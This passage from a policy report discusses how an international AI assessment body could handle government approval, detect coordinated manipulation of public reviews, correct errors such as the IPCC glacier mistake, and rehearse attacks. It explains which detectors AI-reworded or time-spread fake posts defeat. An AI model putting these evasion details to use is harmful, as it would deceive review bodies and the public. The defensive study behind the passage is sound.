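Consensus gets harder as more governments take part. If each of the 107 governments in Berlin had a 1% chance of rejecting a particular sentence, independently of the others, the chance of at least one rejection would be 66% (1 − 0.99^107). Under the Oxford plan, a single rejection would result only in a footnote.

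But the council would also have to approve the final report by two-thirds, so 14 states could block it. They could offer to let the report through in return for an amendment that they could not pass alone. Morse and colleagues could fix this by reversing the final vote, so that the experts publish their report unless 27 states vote to reject it. A group of 14 states could then no longer block the report, though it could still prevent the council from rejecting it.

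The number of votes needed could also depend on how many members vote. In the UN General Assembly, states that abstain do not count towards a two-thirds majority. If the council copied that rule and ten members abstained, 20 states could amend the report and 11 could block an amendment. A fixed requirement of 27 votes would be safer.

A large alliance could still control the text. The bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented has 134 of the UN's 193 members. If it held the same share of the council, it would have about 28 of the 40 seats, enough to pass any amendment. The split between Saudi Arabia and Saint Lucia in Berlin suggests that such a diverse bloc would seldom vote as one. Morse and colleagues would also reserve some seats for each region and want the leading AI countries to have a place. But Washington would probably not accept a rule that let other governments rewrite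 a finding about American companies.

The footnotes are the most useful part of the plan. A government that disagrees must say so under its own name, beside the finding it disputes, and readers still get the finding. But too many would make the report hard to read, and 40 states with three each would add 120. The body could limit each state to a few short footnotes and put longer replies in an appendix.

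### What governments give up in return

Approval exposes the text to pressure, but it also makes the science harder for governments to reject later. In climate negotiations, delegates cannot easily dispute a sentence that their own government accepted. De Pryck considers approval one of the main reasons policymakers respect the IPCC. Campaigners also use the summaries as evidence in court. In its July 2025 opinion on states' climate duties, the International Court of Justice treated the IPCC's reports as the best available science.

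It is hard to say how much of this authority comes from line-by-line approval. Courts also rely on scientific reports that no government has approved, and the IPCC has other strengths, such as its long record and its thousands of reviewers.

A government that approves a summary can still distance itself from the findings. In 2018, after a week of negotiation, the United States joined other governments in approving the summary of the report on 1.5°C of warming. It then had a statement added to the meeting's record that its approval was not an endorsement of all the findings. Two months later, at the yearly UN climate conference, it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

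Because governments don't approve the UN panel's report, nobody can make the panel delete a sentence, but a government can also ignore the whole report without having to explain why. The United States would have been easier to hold to a text its own delegates had approved, but they voted against the panel's membership and would probably have refused to approve a text.

The case for independence is stronger for AI. An approved text would be worth most if it bound the United States and China, but those two governments also have the most reason to weaken it. Approval would also take too long for a yearly report. Under the IPCC's rules, governments normally get at least eight weeks to review a draft. Adding a week for the approval session brings the total to about a sixth of the year, not counting time for revisions.

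Governments still need some way to commit themselves, or the report will have little effect. De Pryck cites researchers who would move the most controversial political questions from the IPCC to a separate process. The UN could do something similar with the panel's report. The experts would publish their summary first, in full. Governments would then have 60 days to state under their own names which main findings they accept, which they dispute, and on what evidence. They could also negotiate a joint statement at the Global Dialogue, but could not change the experts' text.

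Governments might agree on a bland statement and quote it instead of the report. But journalists could compare the two texts on the same day and see which findings the governments had left out. In Berlin, people outside the room had to rely on a leaked draft and one reporting service to learn what the delegates had deleted.

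## Finding manipulation and responding to it

When a government disputes a finding under its own name, the experts can answer its objection. Participants who hide who directs them are harder to deal with, because staff have to identify them first and will often suspect the wrong people.

### What investigators look for

Investigators look for patterns that people acting independently would rarely produce. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), they check how similarly accounts behave, when they act, whether they copy text and which accounts often appear together. During review of a draft, 40 comments might arrive within 10 minutes, or share an odd phrase. The same 30 accounts might comment on the same five passages in every round. A paragraph that would normally attract 30 comments might get 400 over a weekend.

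All of these warning signs can have innocent causes. The young polar scientists who reviewed IPCC drafts together would probably have shown several of them, and a newspaper article can send 400 readers to one paragraph. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected over a million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram. Messages about Gaza and Iran reached ten times their usual daily number on 13 June 2025 because Israel and Iran had gone to war.

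Investigators therefore have to decide how much agreement to expect by chance. In *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026) tested four definitions of chance on 26 social media operations whose members were already known. Detection looked easy in 81% of cases when they assumed that accounts act at random times while active, but in only 36% when they allowed for popular posts attracting a crowd at once.

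*Setting the clock* (2026) explains that a short time window picks out closely synchronised accounts but misses slower ones. A long window catches more of the slower accounts but also links them to innocent people who shared the same post.

### How well detection works

Antonakaki and Ioannidis added false channels to their real Telegram data, so they knew which ones a detector should find. An AI model wrote the campaign's posts about invented organisations or vague rumours and surrounded them with ordinary news. The scores below give the chance that a detector ranks a random false channel above a random genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

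| What the detector compares | Easier campaign | Score | Harder campaign | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel posts the same text | 1.00 | AI rewords each post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Timing | Channels post within five minutes of each other | 0.95–0.97 | Channels spread posts over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar words | Reworded posts that share distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague claims without such names | 0.74–0.80 |
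| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts per channel a day | 1.00 | One vague post per channel a day | 0.87–0.94 |

An attacker can defeat the checks for identical text and timing without giving anything up. Comparing meaning works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English, but the bottom right figure makes it look better than it is. An analyst who examined the ten most suspicious channels in a quiet campaign would have found at most one false channel, because some genuine channels resembled each other more closely than the false ones did.

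The detectors also wrongly flagged some groups of channels more often than others. For one quiet campaign, a setting that caught 80% of the false channels also flagged 17% of the genuine ones. It flagged 30% of the genuine channels on "alternative geopolitics", 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The detector that compared words had a different bias, and during the war it flagged five of the eight Israeli channels.

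People can't reliably spot AI-written comments by reading them. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites research in which people recognised AI-written text only 50 to 52% of the time. Even if they could tell, AI use would be weak evidence of manipulation, since honest reviewers use AI too. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis planted campaigns among simulated channels all run by one AI model, every detector failed because the innocent channels already sounded so alike. Hundreds of reviewers who polish their English with the same model could cause the same problem.

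On the real operations, the best method that Iannucci and colleagues tested reached a median score of 0.62, compared with 0.39 for the best earlier method. A detector scores 1 only if it finds every member and flags nobody else. They told their method how many accounts to look for, which an investigator would not know. Their methods also found an unusually tight cluster in almost every dataset, often made up mainly of accounts outside the operation. A cluster is therefore a reason to investigate further, but not evidence of a campaign.

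Small groups are especially hard to find. Iannucci and colleagues' formulas imply that a group of 20 among 10,000 accounts would need a signal about 15 times as strong as that of a group of 200 before either of the two fast tests they analysed could detect it. Combining several kinds of signal should help, but it improved detection of real operations less than the theory predicts, because most pairs of accounts overlapped in only one or two kinds of activity. Staff still need to watch several kinds, since *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) warns that they often cannot know in advance which one an operation will use.

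These results come from social media, where accounts may post every day for months. Someone who comments once on a draft leaves far fewer traces, so an assessment body should expect worse results.

### Why most people flagged may be innocent

Suppose 10,000 people take part in a review and 200 of them (2%) are false participants. A test that catches 95% of false participants and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones will flag 190 false participants and 490 of the 9,800 honest ones. Only about 28% of the 680 people flagged are false participants.

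The result depends heavily on how common false participants are:

| Share of participants who are false | False participants flagged | Honest people flagged | Share of those flagged who are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 19 | 499 | 4% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |

A further check helps if it relies on different evidence. If staff phoned all 680 people and the calls were as accurate as the test, they would confirm about 180 false participants and wrongly accuse about 25 honest people, so 88% of the accusations would be right. Running another program on the same comments would help much less, because it would tend to make the same mistakes. If the body acted on every accusation, it would still expel those 25 honest people, and the Telegram results suggest that many of them might share a political viewpoint.

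A flag can justify a closer look. Staff might read the flagged person's other comments, ask who employs them, or wait before giving them more rights. A flag should not be enough to expel people, publish their names or throw away their comments.

### The stolen emails

An opponent who cannot change a report may attack the people who wrote it. In November 2009, shortly before a UN climate summit in Copenhagen, someone published about 1,000 emails stolen from the Climatic Research Unit. This small group at the University of East Anglia compiles one of the main records of global temperature, and its scientists had helped write IPCC reports. Critics took the emails as proof that climate scientists had manipulated their data.

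Police investigated for two and a half years without identifying a suspect. According to the BBC's *'ClimateGate'*, they found that the intruders had broken in over the internet, hidden their tracks and laid false trails. A second batch of emails appeared just before the 2011 summit in Durban. The officer in charge thought the timing and choice of material pointed to an attempt to influence the summits.

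The university commissioned an inquiry into the scientists' conduct. In *The Independent Climate Change E-mails Review*, Russell, Boulton and colleagues (2010) concluded that the scientists' honesty and rigour were "not in doubt" and found nothing that might undermine the IPCC's conclusions. To test the claim that the unit had hidden or altered temperature data, they downloaded the data from the original sources and analysed the trends themselves.

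They also found faults. One email mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline" in a graph for a 1999 report. Russell and colleagues judged the graph misleading because the scientists had cut some data short and spliced in other data without making this plain. The unit had also given "unhelpful and defensive" answers to reasonable requests for information. *UEA broke FoI law* (Corbyn, 2010) reported that Britain's information commissioner ruled that the university had broken the law by refusing data to climate sceptics, although it was too late to prosecute. If the unit had published its data and methods earlier, the thieves would have had less to reveal.

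### The glacier error

Two months after the emails appeared, newspapers reported a genuine mistake by the IPCC. Its 2007 report on the impacts of climate change had said that the Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035 if warming continued at the same rate. Carbon Brief's *Glaciergate* (2011) traces the date to a 1999 magazine interview with the glaciologist Syed Hasnain about unpublished research. The environmental group WWF repeated the date in 2005 without checking it, and the IPCC's authors relied on WWF. Another glaciologist, Graham Cogley, thought somebody had misread 2350 in an older report as 2035.

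Before the IPCC published its mistaken claim that Himalayan glaciers would disappear by 2035, reviewers had questioned it. In 2010 the UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, a body created by the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. The council's report, *Climate change assessments* (2010), found that one reviewer had noticed that the draft also said the glaciers would still cover 100,000 square kilometres in 2035. The chapter's authors noted "Missed to clarify this one" and left the text unchanged. Another reviewer pointed them to studies of growing glaciers in the western Himalayas, but they replied that they couldn't get hold of the studies. When India's government asked them to support the claim with a reference or delete it from the draft summary, they deleted it there but left it in the chapter. The council could reconstruct all this because the IPCC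 had kept every review comment and reply.

In November 2009 the Indian glaciologist V. K. Raina published a study indicating that the glaciers would take more than 300 years to melt substantially. The IPCC's chair, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". If he had instead asked his staff to check the IPCC's own source, they could have found the mistake two months before the newspapers did.

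On 20 January 2010, 33 months after the claim was published, the IPCC (2010) admitted that the chapter contained "poorly substantiated estimates" and expressed regret. It began its statement by defending a broader conclusion about glaciers, and did not mention the wrong date or give a corrected one.

The mistake concerned one paragraph in a volume of 938 pages. The Dutch environmental agency PBL checked the report's regional findings and, in *Assessing an IPCC assessment*, reported no errors that would undermine the main conclusions. But Greenpeace's British director called for Pachauri's resignation, and the InterAcademy Council's review, under a $950,000 contract, took up much of the year. PBL's *Opening up scientific assessments for policy* (2013) explains that this and other alleged errors hurt the IPCC's credibility because they were easy to understand and all made climate change look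 worse than it was.

It is less clear how much the public cared. *Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2013) found that Americans' trust in climate scientists fell significantly between 2008 and 2010. But *Trust in Scientists*, from Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, reports that 72% of Americans had at least moderate trust in environmental scientists in 2006 and 74% in 2020. Both can be right if the fall was temporary. In June 2010 only a quarter of Americans remembered hearing about mistakes in the IPCC's report, and most of them could recall no details. The scandal seems to have done more lasting harm to the IPCC's standing among journalists and officials than among the public.

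The error was a wrong date that left the main findings intact, which is too minor to explain a year of trouble. The IPCC's slow and defensive reaction explains much of that trouble, though nobody can fully separate the effect of the error from that of the emails.

### The rules that followed

The InterAcademy Council criticised the IPCC's "slow and inadequate responses" to reports of errors. The IPCC's members made their main decisions once a year, so the council recommended an executive committee that could act between meetings and would include three outsiders. It also wanted authors to flag unpublished sources, and review editors to pick out the most important comments for a detailed answer. In May 2011 governments agreed to create an executive committee and adopted the IPCC's first conflict-of-interest policy (IISD, 2011). They completed their response to the review the next year with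 a communications strategy.

In 2011 the IPCC adopted a procedure for correcting published reports. Anyone can report an error to the secretariat, which must acknowledge the message (IPCC, 2011). If the authors agree that they made a mistake, they write a correction. If they disagree, a small review group examines the claim, and an independent committee of at least three experts can then consider it. If the dispute still continues, the IPCC publishes a "Contested Erratum" with a description of the claimed error and a note that the dispute is unresolved. The procedure covers only errors that the authors could have avoided with the information they had, so nobody can use it to reopen an argument or add new research.

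The IPCC's procedure is much better than having none, and it would suit other assessment bodies if it were faster and more open. A contested claim can pass through four stages of two months each, and there is no deadline for the first decision on whether to act. A yearly report could be out of date by the time a claim is resolved. The IPCC also keeps its list of open cases private and need not publish claims it rejects, so outsiders cannot tell how many complaints it has dismissed.

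### What to do when something goes wrong

An assessment body should keep a public change log for each report. Every entry would give the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the date. The log would also list rejected claims, with a short explanation for each. Within two or three days of a serious complaint, the body could state which passage it is checking and when it expects to finish, so that it would not have to defend or withdraw anything before it knew the facts.

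Someone outside the body should investigate suspected manipulation. Russell and colleagues are a useful model because they consulted the public on which allegations to examine and published their evidence online. But the university under investigation had chosen and paid them, so critics could easily question their independence. The body could avoid this by having a group of national academies name an investigator before any allegation arises, with a budget that the secretariat cannot cut.

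Anyone under suspicion should hear what the evidence is and have time to reply, perhaps two weeks. The Wikimedia Foundation's unexplained bans show why this matters. People who did not take part in the original decision should hear any appeal. Penalties should depend on what the investigator has established:

| What is established | Response |
|---|---|
| A detector has flagged an account | Staff look at the record and may ask questions |
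| Someone left out an employer or a payment | They correct their declaration, and lose the right to individual answers if they do it again |
| Someone used several accounts without pretending to be different experts | Staff merge the accounts and give a warning |
| Someone invented people or credentials | Suspension until after the next report |
| An organisation paid for or directed false identities | The body publishes its name and bars it from taking part for several years |

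The IPCC's error procedure covers mistakes in the text, not misconduct by reviewers, so the body can't use it as a guide to these penalties. The body should start with mild penalties and adjust them as it learns which ones work.

After each confirmed case, the body should publish an incident report that explains what the attackers tried, which passages they targeted and whether the text changed as a result. The experts then need to recheck those passages, leaving out any evidence that came only from false participants. If the remaining evidence still supports a sentence, they should explain why. If it doesn't, they should print the corrected sentence beside the old one. The IPCC did not do this in its statement on the Himalayan glacier error.

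### Accusations as a weapon

People can also use accusations of manipulation to get rid of critics. A government could report its dissidents as a coordinated network, and a company could do the same to campaigners. The experts may also convince themselves that hostile questions are part of an attack. The Climatic Research Unit's critics were often hostile, but they had a legal right to the data. Raina's study contradicted the IPCC, and the IPCC was wrong.

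The best protection is to answer the substance of a comment before asking who sent it. Different staff should handle each task, so that an author who dislikes a comment cannot have its sender investigated. The body should also require evidence from accusers, treat knowingly false accusations as misconduct, and publish how many people it has flagged in each region. If critics of AI companies made up 10% of commenters but 40% of those flagged, staff would need to find out why.

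Publishing data openly can reduce disruption from coordinated information requests. Russell and colleagues thought that a good scheme for publishing data would have removed much of the potential for disruption by large numbers of requests. With such a scheme, an assessment body's staff would rarely need to decide whether a hundred similar requests came from curious readers or an organised campaign.

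### How much to reveal about detection

If a body announces that it looks for comments posted within five minutes of each other, attackers will space theirs further apart. But honest people cannot challenge a false accusation if the body keeps everything secret. As a compromise in their own research, Antonakaki and Ioannidis released their detectors' code but withheld the campaign texts and the prompts that produced them.

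An assessment body could publish the kinds of signals it uses to detect manipulation and how often they are wrong, but keep the thresholds private. An outside auditor would see everything, and accused people would see the evidence in their own case. Secrecy would not protect the body for long, since any competent attacker will guess that identical text looks suspicious. It is safer to rely on measures that still work when everyone knows about them, such as drawing reviewers at random and checking identities before granting editing rights.

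### Rehearsing an attack

Before opening a review to the public, a body could hire a team to try to manipulate the review. The team would invent fake experts, submit misleading comments and offer to help an overworked editor. An outsider would hold a sealed list of everything the team had planted. Afterwards, staff would compare their suspects with the list to learn how many fake participants they had missed and how many honest ones they had wrongly suspected.

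The evidence for rehearsing manipulation campaigns is indirect. In the Telegram experiment, researchers planted campaigns and found that detectors that had looked perfect failed once the planted posts changed slightly. Weiss's machine-written comments on Idaho's health programme were in effect an unannounced rehearsal, and they exposed a weakness in a real consultation. Neither case shows that a body is harder to manipulate after it has rehearsed. A team hired for a rehearsal may also be less patient than whoever took over xz Utils.

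A small rehearsal can show that a defence does not work. If staff caught 10% of false participants on average, they would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 (1 − 0.9^30). If they catch none of the 30, their success rate is probably below 10%. Catching all 30 would be less informative, because real attackers may use methods that the team did not try.

The rehearsal should plant false comments among real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that the AI-run channels in their simulation resembled each other about 40 times as strongly as real channels did, so a test with invented commenters could badly mislead the staff. A team could use a few thousand of the published comments on an old IPCC draft, which would also avoid deceiving volunteers or contaminating a live report.

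The team should also test how the body reacts to bad publicity. It could leave a real error in a practice report, have someone complain about it rudely, and then show the staff an invented newspaper story based on leaked emails. The body would measure how many days the staff take to check the source, admit the mistake and publish a corrected sentence.
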